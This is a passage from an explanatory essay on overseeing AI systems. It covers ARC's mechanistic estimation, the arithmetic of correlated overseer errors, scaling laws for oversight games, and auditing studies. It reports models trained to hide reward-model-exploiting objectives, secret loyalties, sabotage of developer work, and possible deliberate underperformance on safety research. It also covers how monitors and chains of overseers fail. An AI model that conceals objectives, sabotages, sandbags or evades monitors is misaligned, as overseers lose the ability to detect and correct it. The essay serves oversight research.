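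If developers adjust an extractor until it finds the planted secrets, those secrets have effectively become training data. The developers then need new secrets for the final test, preferably planted by other people using other methods. Even then, an extractor with its own objective could do well if it can tell planted secrets from the ones its objective leads it to hide.

A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. An extractor that misses a simple planted word is clearly unreliable for at least some secrets, and researchers can use such failures to compare and improve methods. A high score is also useful because it shows that the extractor can find secrets like the planted ones, but it should not be read as a general rate of honesty.

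### Five reporters, one mistake

If no single check is reliable enough, developers can combine several extractors and investigate whenever any of them raises an alarm. Suppose each of five reporters misses 10% of tampering cases. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same case with probability

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 0.001%. Now suppose that half of each reporter's misses have a shared cause. This cause is present in 5% of cases, and then every reporter fails. In the remaining 95%, each reporter fails independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps its total at 10%. The probability that all five miss is then

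0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, which is 5,000 times as high.

| Number of reporters | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half the misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

Most of the benefit in the right-hand column comes from the second reporter, and even a hundred reporters could not bring the figure below 5%. Each added reporter also produces false alarms. If each one independently flags 2% of safe plans by mistake, five together will flag almost 10%.

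Extractors can share errors for many reasons. They may all learn from labels written by people who are fooled in the same way, or they may start as copies of the same target model. Even AI models from different developers tend to make some of the same mistakes. Combining a probe, an oracle and an autoencoder is therefore likely to help more than training five oracles with different random seeds.

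Developers can estimate how often two reporters make the same errors by testing them on cases with known answers. If each misses 10% of cases and both miss the same 5.3%, they share a weakness, because independent errors would overlap in only about 1%. But the estimate may be too low for the cases that matter most, which are those people don't understand, because there the labelers' own ignorance can cause both reporters to make the same errors.

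### Calculating instead of asking

The Alignment Research Center no longer pursues most of the approaches in its 2021 report. It now wants to calculate facts about a model's behaviour from the model's weights, instead of training a reporter and then trying to show that the reporter is honest.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the idea with an AI model and a detector that classifies the model's outputs as catastrophic or safe. Developers could estimate how often a catastrophe would occur by running the model on random inputs and counting, but this would take far too many runs if catastrophes are extremely rare. Suppose someone discovers from the detector's structure that it reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they also discover that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating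 the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas waiting for all three conditions to occur together would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the model in this way. It has not formally defined the term, but gives an example of what it excludes. Suppose the known structure of a model with *n*-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, and the model outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure gives a reason to expect the same output on other inputs. This is a sensible precaution with a model that may behave well only when its inputs look like a test, though it seems unreasonable for an ordinary program.

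The standard for a good estimator is what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. The estimator receives the model's weights and an explanation of their structure, which must not be much longer than the weights. For any tolerance ε, it may take about as long as running the model 1/ε² times, and its average squared error must be at most

ε² × *variance of the model's output*

The allowed error is what you would expect from averaging 1/ε² random runs. For example, if ε = 0.01 and the outputs are 0 or 1 equally often, the estimator gets as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its typical error must be at most 0.005. An explanation could meet this standard just by stating the answer, so the full version tests the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the same model.

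ARC expects the explanation to be a mathematical object that could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and a person does not have to understand it. In the version ARC considers most useful, a second algorithm watches the model's training and builds the explanation step by step. The estimator does not verify the result. The assurance would come from a guarantee that the whole procedure is accurate on average over the randomness in training. Trust would therefore rest on the algorithm that finds explanations rather than on the explanation. If that algorithm were an opaque learned model without such a guarantee, it could need the same trust as a reporter.

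Another ARC post describes the aim as breaking a large, frightening object into pieces that cannot conspire. Studying neurons one at a time would not achieve this, because no single neuron can be deceptive and the danger lies in how they interact. The pieces must be simple, with errors independent enough that they do not add up to a misleading answer. This independence matters a great deal if developers want to use the estimates in training, because training a target model against its extractor can weaken the extractor.

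### How far the calculations have got

The clearest result is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple layered networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. They prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, this is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments use ReLU, which is more common.

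On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. They did even better on rare events. A one-in-a-million event appears an average of 0.01 times in 10,000 samples, so sampling provides almost no information about its probability. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes estimated the probability of events this rare relative to the number of samples to within 30%, using a similar amount of computation.

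These are advantages over sampling, but a random network contains no knowledge to extract. Training builds specific, complicated correlations into a network, and the current algorithm does not track them. ARC thinks the explanation could specify which correlations matter and be updated at every training step, but it has not shown how to do this in general. The algorithm also works less well on deeper networks. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC on estimates for random networks, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

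Even very small trained networks are hard to understand fully. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, compared with billions in language models. When ARC released the collection in January 2026, the largest model it believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters without fully explaining it.

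Even a perfect estimator would not by itself reveal whether the diamond is safe. It calculates how often a defined function, such as a catastrophe detector, gives a certain result, and a flawless false image could fool the detector. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed finding an explanation for why the predictor normally expects the camera to show a diamond. People could then notice when the same picture arises for a different reason, and treat that as possible tampering without having to define tampering. But ARC says nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly paused this work while it tries to explain ordinary behaviour.

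In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which the director considers less than 50% likely. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme fails, the director sees a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

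## Can a chain of AI overseers be trusted?

ARC cannot yet run its calculations on trained models of a useful size, so developers often use other AI models to check capable ones. A chain of overseers, each helping people check a slightly stronger one, might end the regress of reporters. In the SmartVault, people might verify a small extractor by hand, use it to check a larger one, and then ask that one about the diamond.

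At each step, the current overseer has to be honest and understand the next model well enough to find its faults. People then have to understand the overseer's report and be able to fix the faults, or the chain stops there. If a faulty model passes, people have no better overseer to catch the mistake.

### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability *r* and failures are independent, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *r*ⁿ.

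| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

Assuming that the steps fail independently is cautious, because a chain needs every step to succeed and so does better if failures coincide. If one cause accounted for all the failures, a chain of five steps that each succeed 90% of the time would also succeed 90% of the time. By contrast, shared causes of failure hurt a group of reporters that watch the same plan, because a single correct alarm is enough to protect the diamond.

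A more serious problem is that reliability probably falls along the chain, because the models become harder to check. If five steps succeed with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, the whole chain succeeds only 44% of the time.

### How far ahead the next model can be

Developers can make each step easier by making it smaller, but then they need more steps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study this trade-off with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In each of four games, one language model plays the overseer and another tries to get past it. Every model has two ratings in each game, one for each role, because a model may be better at hiding something than at finding it. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

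1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer that is 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They used this comparison to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the final model were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

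| Game | The overseer's task | Oversight succeeds | As models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret opponent | 13.5% | Overseers gain more than opponents |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Judges gain, debaters stay level |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% | Opponents gain more than overseers |
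| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Overseers gain, opponents stay roughly level |

These results are poor, especially since they assume the best number of steps for each game. Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

The best number of steps depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Let *g* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let *a* be the overseer's advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. In the simplest case, ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. With *n* equal steps, the opponent at each step is then ahead by *g*/*n* − *a*, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

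[1 / (1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400))]ⁿ

The table applies this formula to a gap of 500 points.

| Number of steps | No advantage | Advantage of 200 points | Advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5.3%** | 15.1% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | **18.4%** | 49.5% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 16.4% | **49.9%** |
| 5 | 0.6% | 10.7% | 44.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3.0% | 28.6% |

An overseer without an advantage will probably lose at every step, so adding steps lowers the chance of success. A second step helps slightly when the overseer has a modest advantage, and chains help much more when the advantage is large. With an advantage of 1,000 points and a gap of 1,500, a single step succeeds about 5% of the time and nine steps succeed about 93% of the time. Finding a kind of oversight that favours the overseer therefore seems more important than adding steps. An extractor might provide such an advantage, because an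 overseer that can read a model's activations has more information than one that sees only the model's words. The overseers in these four games could not read activations.

In the actual games, the two roles improved at different rates. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

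Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated only single steps and calculated how a chain would perform. They treated the steps as independent, although a real chain could compound errors or reduce them. They also told the opponents to deceive, but a model that learned to deceive in training might behave differently. The exact percentages are therefore less useful than the relationship between the overseer's advantage and the number of steps.

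They also point out that developers may need oversight to work for every new generation of models. If it fails 10% of the time, the chance that it has never failed drops below half at the seventh generation.

### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

Small steps keep the overseer close to the next model in ability, but they may also make the two models similar in other ways. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' mistakes overlap. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, an earlier measure gives them a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting different wrong answers as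 disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each answer.

In one study, researchers asked nine language models to judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

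For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which do have an answer key, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

A judge from another developer may not be independent either. Goel and colleagues compared the errors of 130 models, pairing only models from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, the models at the top of a chain will be the most likely to share a blind spot, and people will also be least able to notice it there.

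Similarity also matters when an overseer trains the next model instead of judging it. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The strong models started at an average accuracy of 75.1%. Their weaker teachers scored 4.1 points higher because they had already trained on the tasks, but the students gained 7.4 points and overtook them. The students gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from their teacher's.

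These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that proving a causal effect would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable. They also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Still, the results are a good reason to be careful with extractors copied from their targets. A copy is well suited to reading the target's activations, but it may share the target's errors and could inherit its aims. A less similar model would probably judge the copy's reports better than a second copy would.

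### People searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games provide more direct evidence about overseers. In these games, one group of researchers gives a model a secret flaw and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used invented documents to teach a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 supposed errors in reward models. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal its reason for doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

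Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send the model messages | No | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of a large sample of training data. Two teams used sparse autoencoders. The third got the model to continue a fake private note, which mentioned reward models, and searched the data for names that had appeared in the model's training examples.

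Marks and colleagues warn that the game may have been unrealistically easy, because a real objective could emerge from training data that never states it. Only four teams played, and they differed in size, so the hours they took do not show which tools are best. But the game suggests that auditors should look for evidence outside the model, because a team that found the relevant training documents could read them without trusting any tool that had led it there.

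### AI models as auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI auditors, which Anthropic built because people are slow and cannot play the same game twice. One of them, an investigator that had interpretability tools and could search the training data, solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early idea. When another agent combined the findings of many investigators, the success rate rose to 42%.

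This is a large improvement, but four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The investigators were probably making some of the same mistakes, or the agent that combined their findings did not always recognise the right answer.

Another agent builds tests for a behaviour that researchers specify. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The last agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for problems that nobody has specified. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

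Anthropic also lists some limits. Researchers developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it, and the planted behaviours may not resemble real ones. The agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in a way a person wouldn't.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, tested a much larger set of models. The researchers gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make up to ten guesses about the behaviour each time. With conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in about 37% of investigations. The best tools used another model to write a wide variety of prompts for the target, and raised this to just over 50% without reading activations.

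Activation oracles were the best of the tools that looked inside the model. In one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents, they helped on eight of the 14 behaviours. For a hidden opposition to AI regulation, the success rate rose from 0% to 88%. In other cases, their answers were too general or too noisy to help.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by asking another model whether the tool's output was enough to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's results. Sometimes the agent used a good tool only five or ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. In other cases, it followed a false lead, or saw the right behaviour and dismissed it as incidental.

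A chain can therefore lose information between an extractor and the overseer that reads its output, even if neither is deceptive. In the SmartVault example, an extractor might report that the camera's picture was false, but the overseer might treat this as another odd remark and leave it out of its summary.

### One auditor and a person

Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to make the sabotage hard to detect. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each saboteur and each of two harmless models. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

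He identified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's summary report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

For the other two, the agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, including cases where a model stated its hidden goal outright. But the agent left these findings out when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

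The harmless models in this test were unusually erratic. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if they had been compared with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. But all three sometimes acted openly, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would do against a model that hides its intentions or recognises a test. Anthropic has since made the scenarios in Petri, the auditing tool, more realistic so that models are less likely to notice they are being tested.

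Anthropic has also used an auditing agent to test models from OpenAI as well as its own. It found worrying behaviour in simulated situations from all of them, but judged none to be egregiously misaligned. Audits between companies should reduce conflicts of interest, though Goel and colleagues' results suggest that auditor and target may still share some errors.

### Can people recover from a broken step?

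Treutlein and colleagues could rescue the audit because a person could read the transcripts and recognise sabotage. In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth (2022) argues that people will not be able to recover this way when they most need to. He compares using one powerful AI to restrain another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. His main objection is that such plans are brittle, because something unforeseen always goes wrong and people who rely on an AI to notice problems cannot notice when that AI has failed. He adds that if they had a better way to detect misalignment in the next model, they would already have used it on the overseer.

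Some commenters replied that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computers, for example, store extra copies of data to correct errors. Redundancy could also improve a chain of overseers. If three independent overseers, each right 90% of the time, voted at every step, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time, and five steps would succeed 87% of the time instead of 59%.

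Wentworth answers that error correction depends on a well-tested theory of how information gets corrupted, and that nothing comparable exists for alignment. Another commenter made the related point that safety engineering usually relies on failures being mostly independent. The evidence that models share errors supports this side of the argument.

A different reply defends the stepwise version of the plan, which starts with an ordinary policeman, whom people understand. Each generation trains a slightly more powerful successor that still does what its predecessor wants. If a generation could not make its successor safe, it would say so and the process would stop. Wentworth thought that a chain of 100 creatures between the policeman and Godzilla would only create more opportunities for failure. The commenter proposed many interlocking chains, so that people could survive the failure of one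 link.

Both replies could be right about different failures. Interlocking chains should help with random errors, which another overseer can catch, but much less with errors that come from something all the overseers learned. The promise to stop also depends on an overseer being able to detect when a task is beyond its ability, and some extractors are just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

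One commenter argued that people might get more truth from several competing AI systems than from one, just as voters and small countries often do better when powerful parties compete for their support. Wentworth doubted that people would have enough influence to make the competition serve them once the systems were much more capable than humans.

Wentworth's objection is narrower than his comparison suggests, because it applies only to plans in which an AI overseer is the main source of safety. He accepts that developers could add an overseer to a plan that had already solved the hard parts of alignment by other means. He thinks an AI overseer might also work with excellent interpretability tools, but that the tools would then provide nearly all of the safety.

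This seems right if people can use the tools directly. But the tools may produce more results than people can read, in which case an AI overseer is useful even if people can check each of its findings. Alignment researchers also already benefit from AI they don't have to trust much. *Utilizing AI for alignment*, a record of a conversation with Wentworth, gives the example of a search engine that uses a language model.

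### A human-level researcher

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wants to hand alignment research itself over to AI. In 2023, he co-led a team at OpenAI that aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) reports that he thinks aligning a model far smarter than people is much harder than building one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. The automated researcher could then work on aligning the smarter model.

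Under this plan, people only have to make the first step, at a level where they can still follow the work. They can rerun an experiment or look for a mistake in a proof, whoever wrote it. The plan would also produce far more research than people could do alone, which matters if other AI systems are speeding up the development of new models.

Alignment research often has no answer that people can check quickly. Transformer compares this to medicine, where a prominent 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease influenced the field for nearly 20 years despite containing clear evidence of fraud. An automated researcher could build on a false result much faster. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says that reinforcement learning also discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they would lose reward for it.

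Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that an AI capable enough to help substantially with safety work could also disempower humanity, so developers need a good deal of alignment before they hand that work over. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public test for whether a model is ready to do safety research independently. Leike said in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models were not really superhuman.

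Greenblatt replies to such worries that people may have no better option if progress speeds up. That is a good reason to try to build an automated researcher, but not to believe its reports.

### Specialised assistants

A human-level researcher would be hard to trust partly because its abilities would be broad. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for AI oversight, instead wants overseers that are very good at a few tasks. Schwettmann (2025) argues in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that these specialised overseers can keep pace with new models if they train on large amounts of data about safety. For example, Transluce trains investigator agents to find situations in which a model shows a behaviour that people described in advance.

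The approach relies on tasks whose solutions are hard to find but easier to check. Finding a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice may take millions of attempts, but once an agent has found one, anyone can run it and read the answer. People therefore don't have to trust the agent, and they can reward it automatically for real discoveries.

A specialised overseer can also be much smaller than the model it examines. Transluce trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters to describe what makes individual neurons fire. Another language model could predict a neuron's activity better from this model's descriptions than from those of GPT-4, a far larger general model.

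This is encouraging for the first steps of a chain, since a small overseer is less likely to have surprising abilities or aims. But as with natural language autoencoders, this kind of score can favor wording that suits the other language model rather than people. Transluce's researchers checked some descriptions by hand, and those with higher scores did seem better.

The approach is weaker for problems that remain hard to check after someone has found them. A model might deliberately do slightly worse safety research than it could, and even an expert reviewing the work might not notice. People might be able to break such a problem into simpler parts and verify each one separately. This helps only if verifying the parts is enough to verify the whole, and obfuscated arguments create the same difficulty for debate.

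Specialised assistants also don't remove the danger of training a model against its overseer. A capable enough target may learn to deceive even an assistant that judges its outputs better than any person. Developers could use the assistant only for audits, which would give the target much less opportunity to learn the assistant's weaknesses. They would then have to fix problems another way, for example by finding and removing the training data that caused them.

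### Where a chain can begin

Ideally, an overseer would monitor a model from the first step of training and steer it away from deception before it became deceptive. If the model becomes deceptive early in training, it may be able to control what an overseer introduced later can find.

At the start of training, however, a model's weights are random, so it has no knowledge to extract or aims to detect. An overseer built from the same model would be useless at that point, because it needs to understand language and have some idea of what people would object to. Models usually learn both in their initial training on large amounts of text. So if the model and its overseer develop together, some of the training has to happen without effective oversight.

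Developers can avoid this by using an overseer from an earlier generation, which is already trained when the new model's training starts. But that overseer also went through initial training, as did any model that oversaw it, so the first model in the chain must have learned without an AI overseer. People can trust that first model if it is too weak to deceive them or small enough to inspect, but a very weak model may not be able to help them judge the next one.

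Most of the larger extractors start from a language model that has already finished its initial training. Their developers can watch every step of the later training on activations, but oversight that begins then does not cover the initial training.
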